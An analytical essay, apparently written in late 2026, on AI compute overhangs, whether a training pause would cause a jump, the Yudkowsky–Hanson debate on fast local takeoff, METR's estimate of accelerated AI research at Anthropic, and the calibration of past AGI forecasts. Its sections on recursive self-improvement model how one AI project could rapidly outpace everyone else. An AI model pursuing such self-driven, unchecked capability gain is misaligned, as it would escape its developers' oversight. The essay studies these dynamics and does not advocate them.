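For most of 2026 there was little sign of idle hardware. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*). A few days later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading developers feared they had bought too little computing power. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling as the chips aged, but then rose. In October, Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google had cut the computing power allotted to one of the researcher Noam Shazeer's teams, less than two years after paying $2.7 billion to bring him back. Shazeer soon left for OpenAI.

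The market then loosened. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to its figures, as reported in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a smaller fall of 10 per cent in November for the B300 and GB300, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

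Chip rents can fall without a collapse in demand. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) attributes the fall largely to new supply, including SpaceX's plan to rent out part of a three-gigawatt build-out. New American export rules also put about 300 megawatts of computing, previously rented to foreign customers, back on the market. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that rents were falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips and still rising for large, tightly connected clusters. SpaceX itself was trying to rent chips to run its Grok model so that it could use all of its Colossus 2 data centre for training.

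Training a leading model requires a large, fast cluster, but running copies does not, because each copy needs only a few chips. The chips that became easier to rent could therefore run copies. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 300 megawatts is enough for 150,000 chips. If each chip ran 17 copies of the model in the earlier example, the hardware made available by one rule change would run about 2.5 million copies.

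Under AI Impacts' definition, hardware counts toward an overhang if its owners could divert it to powerful AI, even if it is already in use. Owners would divert busy chips if a new model earned more than the chips' current work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of the total could in principle rent all the rest and run ten times as many copies, but no more than that until more chips arrived. It would also have to outbid everyone else, and existing contracts would slow it down.

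Epoch AI found that the number of AI agents the world's hardware can run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which limit the number of agents more than raw speed does.

### Would a pause create an overhang?

In AI policy debates, "overhang" often refers to what might happen after a pause. If governments stopped developers from training more powerful models for two years while chips continued to improve and accumulate, the first training run after the pause could be much larger than the last one before it. Society would then skip the intermediate models that would have given some warning.

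The size of that jump depends mostly on chip purchases during the pause. Suppose that, without a two-year pause, the largest training runs would have doubled every six months, growing 16-fold. If companies keep buying chips at the same pace to run their existing models, developers can make the whole 16-fold jump as soon as the pause ends. If companies instead hold their spending level, their computing power grows only through better price-performance, and the jump is about twofold. Developers are then still three doublings, or 18 months, behind where they would have been, and the pause has created hardly any overhang.

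People who doubt that a pause in AI development would lead to a jump in progress cite the lack of precedents. AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had surged after a halt because an important input had improved in the meantime, and found no clear example. A reader replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. This is a good reply, because the lack of precedents is weak evidence if few other technologies depend so heavily on a single input with so many other uses.

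Another reason for doubt is that investors prefer to move in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they could in theory scale up computing by several orders of magnitude at once, but that the cost and uncertain returns push them to build a little and see what it earns before building more. That would slow a catch-up that required new data centres, but it would do little to slow one that used data centres already running older models, since the owners would only have to change what the chips were doing. Even then, engineers would still have to solve the problems of much larger training runs, which they normally work up to one size at a time.

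The effect of a pause on algorithms is harder to estimate. Researchers could keep testing ideas in small experiments during the pause and apply them all afterwards, which would add to the jump. But some of the most important improvements show their value only at large scale, so a pause in large training runs would slow that research too. Safety researchers would also have two more years to study existing models, which could make even a large jump less dangerous than the same progress without a pause.

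The November rental market illustrates on a small scale why the form of a restriction matters. The export rules changed who could use certain chips but left the chips available to others. A ban on large training runs would have much the same effect if companies could still build data centres for other purposes. Limits on making or installing chips would avoid most of the accumulation of chips, which was Sandberg's reason for mentioning a slower Moore's law, but they would cost far more and meet more resistance. A cheaper option is to end the pause gradually by capping how much larger each training run may be than the last.

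## Whether self-improvement would be sudden and local

The last premise in the hardware argument is that AI will improve itself rapidly once it is as able as its designers. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, and again in person in 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about whether one project would suddenly leave everyone else behind.

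### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He expected a single AI, perhaps built by a small team, to become much more capable within weeks or hours, pass the rest of the world, and soon produce technology that would have taken people decades.

He explained the speed by comparing two ways of holding a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth feeds on itself:

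dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt).

Human researchers working on AI are like an investor who spends the interest, because their brains stay the same however good the AI gets. An AI that rewrites its own program is like an investor who reinvests it. Yudkowsky thought this feedback would either die out quickly or explode, since anything in between would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". A commenter objected that the growth rate can have any value. Compound interest can be 1 per cent a year or 1 per cent a second, so the equation gives no reason to expect a takeoff in hours rather than decades.

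Yudkowsky argued that the explosion would stay local because AI projects could not easily use each other's work. The designs he saw at conferences were so different that he found it hard to imagine passing knowledge between any two of them. Even two AIs with the same design would each form its own concept of an apple, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He also thought only about ten major insights, and possibly just one or two, separated the AI of the time from a mind that could take off.

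Hanson thought most useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He wrote that new technologies begin in a great variety of styles and then converge on what later seems the obvious design. He expected that once AI designs had converged, their makers would trade parts, methods and knowledge, as other industries do. No project could then get far ahead of the suppliers and rivals it depended on, so the whole economy would speed up together.

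| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | A few deep insights | Many small improvements and a lot of knowledge |
| Will designs converge? | Not before takeoff | Yes, as the technology matures |
| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, once designs are similar |
| Who takes off? | One project, possibly a small one | The economy as a whole |

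### How the premises fared

Designs converged, as Hanson expected, and an improvement to the transformer can now help developers working on very different problems.

Methods also spread between companies. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with less computing power to keep up. It can improve its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copy their innovations, or use their models, for example by training on their output. Only the first could put it ahead. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

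Developers now try hard to prevent copying. When Anthropic redacted METR's report on its research, it said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have little reason to do this if rivals couldn't use the information, so the redaction supports Hanson's view that methods transfer. But secrecy can keep an improvement inside one company for a while. Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to have that effect.

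Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the insides of trained networks. Engineers can average the weights of two models that began as copies of the same partly trained network, and the result often works. The method generally fails for networks trained separately, because a given weight has a different function in each. Two such models represent information differently, but both can process English, so a developer can train one on text the other generated. Yudkowsky underestimated how much knowledge can pass between systems that way.

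The idea that a small team could build self-improving AI has held up worst. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. But development by five companies is also far from the economy-wide process Hanson expected.

The leading AI companies are close together. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked a Google model first. Less than three weeks later, its "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Such rankings leave out models that companies have not released, so the real gaps could be larger.

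Money might separate the leading companies faster than secret insights do. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. A company that kept up such an advantage would see its revenue about triple relative to its rival's every year, and could spend the extra money on computing.

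### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 one reader went through about 700 pages of the debate, scored the predictions that events had already tested, and put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, the hand-entered store of knowledge that Hanson admired, and more narrowly on whether AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson won on the sharing of learned content and methods, and on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky's guess that a 1996 desktop might run a human-level mind counted against him on computing power.

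The scorer couldn't settle how much AI would need the knowledge people have built up. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without seeing a human game. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design can do without human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly. Language models, which are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

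Several commenters thought the scoring was too kind to Hanson. One recalled that he had expected intelligence to need custom engineering for each skill, whereas a single network trained on text can do many different jobs. Another imagined sending researchers in 2008 either modern chips or the paper describing the transformer. This commenter thought the chips might have helped them invent the transformer somewhat sooner, but with the paper they would have made quick progress on the hardware they had and then bought more. This is a fair argument for the value of ideas, though the transformer's advantage is small on small computers.

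One commenter would have postponed judgment on most of the questions because so much could change before an intelligence explosion. This is the best reason not to read much into the score. The score covers the conditions that Yudkowsky and Hanson expected before such an explosion, and in 2023 there was hardly any evidence about the feedback loop itself.

### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The METR team was equal to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose at a fairly steady rate from March 2024 to October 2025,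 and had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It got a lower figure, 1.4, from all developers' models together. To explain this, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

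A single much larger model could produce the same pattern by causing one jump, followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models do not rule out this explanation. But Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes a single jump less likely.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also describes a pilot experiment that tested the effect of better AI directly. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than the index, but the experiment covered only one task,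 with an easily measured result.

### How much faster the researchers must be

To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure in three steps.

Better models come partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while training runs grow as before, algorithms must contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times as fast.

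Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing for their experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays the same, the research labour needed grows with the square of the speedup, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that each Anthropic researcher now does ten days' work in a day.

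Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems consistent with this. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that one of Anthropic's earlier models had produced even a fourfold speed-up.

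A calculation from code gives a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. The standard formula for combining two inputs then gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

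Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and some of the code is barely useful. He made this calculation in July, when the models were weaker, but 2.5 is still far below 10.

More computing for experiments could explain part of the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

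research progress = labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45.

Tripling progress with the same computing requires 7.4 times as much labour. With twice as much computing it requires 4.2 times as much labour, and with three times as much computing, three times as much. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to give its researchers more computing as AI made them more productive, and that counting this extra computing cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80 per cent to less than half.

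Lorica reports that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records, which weakens his argument. If he is right, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks, because better software does not create new chips.

### What the companies say about themselves

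Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

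The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. In its amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026), Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and is weaker evidence than METR's report that the rate of progress has already doubled. Cotra thought, after reading METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

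Decrypt (October 2026), in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

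A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026). Both statements can be true. If research is getting harder, AI may be doing a growing share of it just to keep progress steady. Google's experience may also have changed between the report and the interview.

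These reports are good evidence that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, and moderate evidence that it has sped up progress at one company. Nobody has reported a jump within weeks or hours.

### Whether each gain pays for the next

A speed-up can happen once and stop. For an explosion, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research going on. Economists often use an equation of this form:

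dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant, λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way (λ = 1 means they don't), and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β),

where k is another constant. The outcome depends on r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

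| r | Each doubling takes | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | the same time | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 59 months | 27 years |

If r is above 1, growth accelerates until the equation reaches infinity or, in practice, until something outside the equation limits it. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

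Yudkowsky was right that steady growth needs an exact value of r, but other values don't imply an explosion within hours. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold improvement takes more than three years, which is a soft takeoff. The commenter who asked about m also had a point, because the length of the first doubling matters as much as r. If it were six days instead of six months, every time in the table would be about thirty times shorter.

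To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research has grown. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, which means efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. If research input also doubled once a year, r would be 1.5. Their plausible range of 5 to 14 months gives values of r from 2.4 down to 0.9, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

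The true uncertainty is wider still. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold, and that much of the progress may come from better data. Some of the progress also came from designs that help mainly at large scale, so those gains would be smaller if computing power stopped growing.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that AI able to do all AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would fit in more than ten. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of poor data, but a small change in r would reverse it.

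### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The equation also assumes that more AI researchers are enough, without more computing. AI software is easy to copy, but its experiments need data centres, which are harder to add. Greenblatt's exponents, which Kwa and Tadepalli both used in 2026, give labour 55 per cent of the weight, so doubling labour while computing stays fixed adds only 0.55 of a doubling in research input. An r of 1.5, measured while both inputs were growing, would then fall to about 0.8. For an explosion with fixed computing, the measured r would have to be above 1.8.

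Better algorithms partly make up for this by reducing the computing that many experiments need. If that amount fell for every experiment as fast as AI became more efficient, fixed hardware would no longer hold research back and the threshold would return to 1. But researchers also have to check that ideas work in the largest models, and those tests use a large share of the available computing however efficient the software is.

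Greenblatt's formula is itself a guess about how well one input can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. When it is 1, as in his formula, extra labour always helps, though less and less. Below 1, labour eventually runs into a ceiling. Above 1, labour can largely replace computing. With the same weights and fixed computing, research speeds up by these factors:

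| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 13 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 45 | 318 |

The three cases differ by less than a factor of three with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times the labour. The smaller difference is within the uncertainty about what is happening at Anthropic, so a company could see a healthy speed-up today and not know that it was close to the ceiling.

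In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Their main model gave 2.58, which would let labour replace computing. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier getting larger as models do, the estimate fell to about zero, meaning that extra labour would hardly help without extra computing. Both estimates rest on data from the same few companies, which isn't enough to tell which is right.

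According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this largely on trust.

The supply of computing is still growing, which makes the dispute less urgent than it sounds. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, enough on its own to raise research input by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If computing grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research input would rise about fivefold. However, Epoch AI expects the world's total chip production to constrain the top developers within a few years. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and building much faster would require dramatic economic changes. If the self-improvement loop still requires more computing by then, the output of chip factories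 will limit its speed.

### The case from chess and from harder ideas

Sceptics doubt that the self-improvement loop can keep going. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the hypothesis need extraordinary evidence for the rapid and sustained growth it predicts, and have not supplied it. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought much slower growth in what computers can do.

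In 2018 Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, made a similar argument from chess. For decades the speed of computers and the efficiency of programs improved exponentially, yet the ratings of the best chess programs rose roughly in a straight line. If intelligence responds to better inputs in the same way, an AI would gain only a fixed amount of ability from each doubling of its own efficiency.

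A straight line in chess ratings depends on the scale, though. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a chess program's odds of winning by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Neither scale measures how useful a slightly better AI researcher would be. Chess programs also don't design chess programs, so their history contains no feedback loop.

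The loop also doesn't require each AI to become cleverer, because doubling efficiency allows twice as many equally capable copies to run on the same computers. Felten's data don't count against this, though the copies would need computing power for their experiments and could interfere with each other's work.

Thorstad's point about ideas is correct, but it is not enough to rule out an explosion. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of research, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Although ideas became much harder to find, each doubling of research still produced about five doublings in density, so r was about 5. This did not cause an explosion in chip progress,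 because people designed the chips and factories had to make them. Progress in AI software would fizzle out only if ideas got harder to find much faster than they did for chips. Some estimates do point that way, including one published in 2024 for the chess program Stockfish, which gave an r a little below 1.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, because the shortage of computing for experiments is such a bottleneck and nobody has solved it. He is also right about the standard of evidence. METR's report covers about one year of faster progress at one company, and a year is too short to show whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

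### What a short lead is worth

No AI has yet designed its successor without people. Anthropic says full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable. No one has tested how quickly AI can improve when AI labour grows but computing power stays the same, because developers keep buying chips.

Participants in the debate also treated speed and locality as more separate than they are. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, the company's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as theirs. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes its software eight times as efficient. With a tenth of the world's AI computing power, the company could then do nearly as much AI work as everyone else combined. Even if Hanson is right that designs converge and knowledge spreads, one project could still get far ahead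 if rivals need months to copy advances that it makes in weeks.

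## The dated forecasts and what they teach about calibration

Yudkowsky and Hanson could argue about how a takeoff would go without saying when it would start, but most writers of the period named years, some of which have passed.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Checking this requires a clearly described event, a date and a probability. The forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s nearly always included a date, but they often described the event vaguely and almost never included a probability.

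### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues against forecasts based on the brain. It opens with an imaginary Moravec presenting his 1988 book *Mind Children* and projecting strong AI for about 2010. If Moravec did predict that date, he was wrong, but his defenders say his date was closer to 2030.

The book supports the defenders. Its first sentence, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted, is "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", which means by 2038. A later section is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means by 2028.

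The year 2010 comes from Moravec's forecast about hardware. He thought a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations per second, and wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers would by 2030. Yudkowsky's date follows only if AI arrives with the first machine that is fast enough. Moravec didn't expect that, and he recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s even one supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely.

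He spelled out the reasoning ten years after the book, in a reply to Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year, a workstation costs the same, and the price of computing halves every year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. A funder could bring the date forward by firing researchers and giving the survivors bigger machines:

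| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 |
| 10 | a $10 million-a-year supercomputer | 14 |

Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years. He therefore expected human-level AI to arrive when ordinary researchers had computers as powerful as a brain, some time after the first supercomputer reached that power.

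In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast that brain-equivalent computing would be available at a personal price by about 2028 to 2030, and that robots with human intelligence would be common by 2038. The hardware came early. In 2004 Virginia Tech got more than 10 trillion operations per second out of 1,100 Apple computers that cost about $6 million, and by 2020 a $499 games console was fast enough to meet the forecast. The deadline for the robots is still 12 years away. Moravec's prediction that a general-purpose household robot would be available within ten years was wrong.

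### Why Moravec's date moved by 46 years

Yudkowsky's version fits Moravec's earlier views better. In 1974 Moravec thought a trillion operations per second would match the brain. He estimated that an Apollo-scale project could reach that speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million cheap processors. By 1998 he had raised the target to 100 trillion operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2030.

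Two changes in his assumptions account for 42 of the 46 years. He had found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, which is a halving every 18 months. At that rate, raising the target a hundredfold adds 6.6 halvings, or 10 years. Cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds 21.5 halvings, or 32 years. Three quarters of the 42 years therefore comes from the smaller budget, which reflects his change of mind about who would pay.

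Moravec considered Apollo-scale spending on AI in 1974 but had ruled it out by 1998. AI companies have since spent on that scale, so his earlier idea was close to the route that AI took. A developer can get the computing for a training run by buying better chips, spending more, running the chips for longer or finding a method that needs fewer operations. A forecast that tracks only one of these will be wrong whenever another becomes the main source of progress.

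In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec gave even later dates than he had before. He expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, and gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. He also expected that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people and about as clever as lizards, able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but nobody was selling one that year.

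### The forecasts in December 2026

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Kurzweil's forecasting record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). The researcher Ben Garfinkel collected Yudkowsky's early predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gave his best-known dates in a 2011 questionnaire and on his blog.

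| Forecast | Event | Date | Stated confidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 | "I believe" | Not yet tested |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines match the brain's computing power | 2020s | None | Close, with three years left |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Would "be surprised" otherwise | Did not come before 2005; the later limit is open |
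| Bostrom, 1998 | Hardware for human-level AI exists | By 2025 | "Likely" | Held, on his estimates of the brain |
| Bostrom, 1998, with a 2008 note | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Under 50 per cent | Not yet tested |
| Kurzweil | A machine passes as human in a long conversation | By 2029 | A $20,000 bet | Not yet tested |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | None | Not yet tested |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology | By 2010 | "My own guess" | Wrong |
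| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses people | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | "Best guess" | Wrong |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2018, 2028, 2050 | 10, 50 and 90 per cent | The median is two years away |

The hardware forecasts are easy to judge once everyone agrees which operations to count. Yudkowsky's two forecasts are also easy to judge, because nobody had built transformative nanotechnology by 2010, and by 2020 his team had not built the AI he had forecast.

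Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is unusually well defined because he and Mitchell Kapor, the computing pioneer who bet against it, agreed on rules for the test. Three judges each spend two hours talking by text with each of four candidates, three people and a computer. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. It is much harder to pass as human for two hours with a judge who knows how language models fail.

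Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is poorly defined because he described the Singularity as a profound transformation of human capability, without precise criteria. He also described it in terms of computing power, which can be measured. His 2001 curve gives about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045. If price-performance doubles every two years from its late-2025 level, $1,000 will buy about 9 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2045, more than 20 million times fewer. The transformation could still happen by 2045 without the hardware he expected.

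The event Vinge forecast is vaguer than it looks, because he allowed for several routes to it, including people working closely with computers. He thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He clearly meant more than that by his forecast, since he expected the new intelligence to set off runaway progress, which has not yet happened, but on a loose reading the forecast was already true when he made it. Bostrom's stricter definition of superintelligence requires a mind much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, so AI's success in mathematics is not enough to meet it.

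### How sure they were

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be "surprised" if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He could have meant that dates outside that range had a 20 per cent chance, or a 2 per cent chance. An arrival in 2034 would make him badly wrong if he meant 2 per cent, but only slightly unlucky if he meant 20.

Bostrom's 2008 note was an improvement, but "under 50 per cent" is still too broad, because it is consistent with a forecast of either 45 per cent or 5 per cent. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, the penalty is 0.30 for a forecast of 45 per cent and 0.90 for a forecast of 5 per cent.

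Legg gave the best forecast of the period, because he gave a whole distribution. His 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates were 7, 17 and 39 years ahead. Each wait is a little over twice the one before, so the dates fit a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve in which equal steps multiply the wait instead of adding to it. On that curve, human-level AI had about a 43 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Someone who thinks it has not arrived can rule out the years that have passed and rescale the remaining probabilities, which moves the median to about 2036. This later median follows from the original numbers, so it doesn't mean that the forecast failed. The calculation ignores everything learned since 2011, and the progress of AI since then is a strong reason to choose an earlier date.

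Legg's numbers also show how hard it is to state uncertainty consistently. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast was log-normal with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. Counted from the start of 2012, those are waits of 16 and 13 years. In a log-normal distribution,

σ² = (2/3) × ln(mean / mode),

where σ measures the spread. Here σ² is 0.14, which puts the 90 per cent date at about 2036. In the questionnaire it was 2050. The two forecasts, made in the same year by someone who knew the mathematics, have almost the same centre and differ by 14 years at the late end.

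Legg also expected that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Even if a forecast gives a clear probability, people can't score it if they disagree about whether the event has happened.

### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

Kurzweil made enough short-range predictions for others to score them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 at length. When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of its predictions that seemed wrong, Kurzweil objected that it was unfair to single out seven of 108. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a few years. Together these made up 94.4 per cent of the predictions.

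Later in 2010 Kurzweil published a full review with different totals. He now counted 147 predictions, of which 115 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the predictions, and those entirely correct by the deadline make up 78 per cent.

Outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly than he did. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. A little over 40 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", about half of Kurzweil's own score. Armstrong had earlier graded ten of the predictions himself before reading Kurzweil's review. When he read it, he found that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with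 the book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

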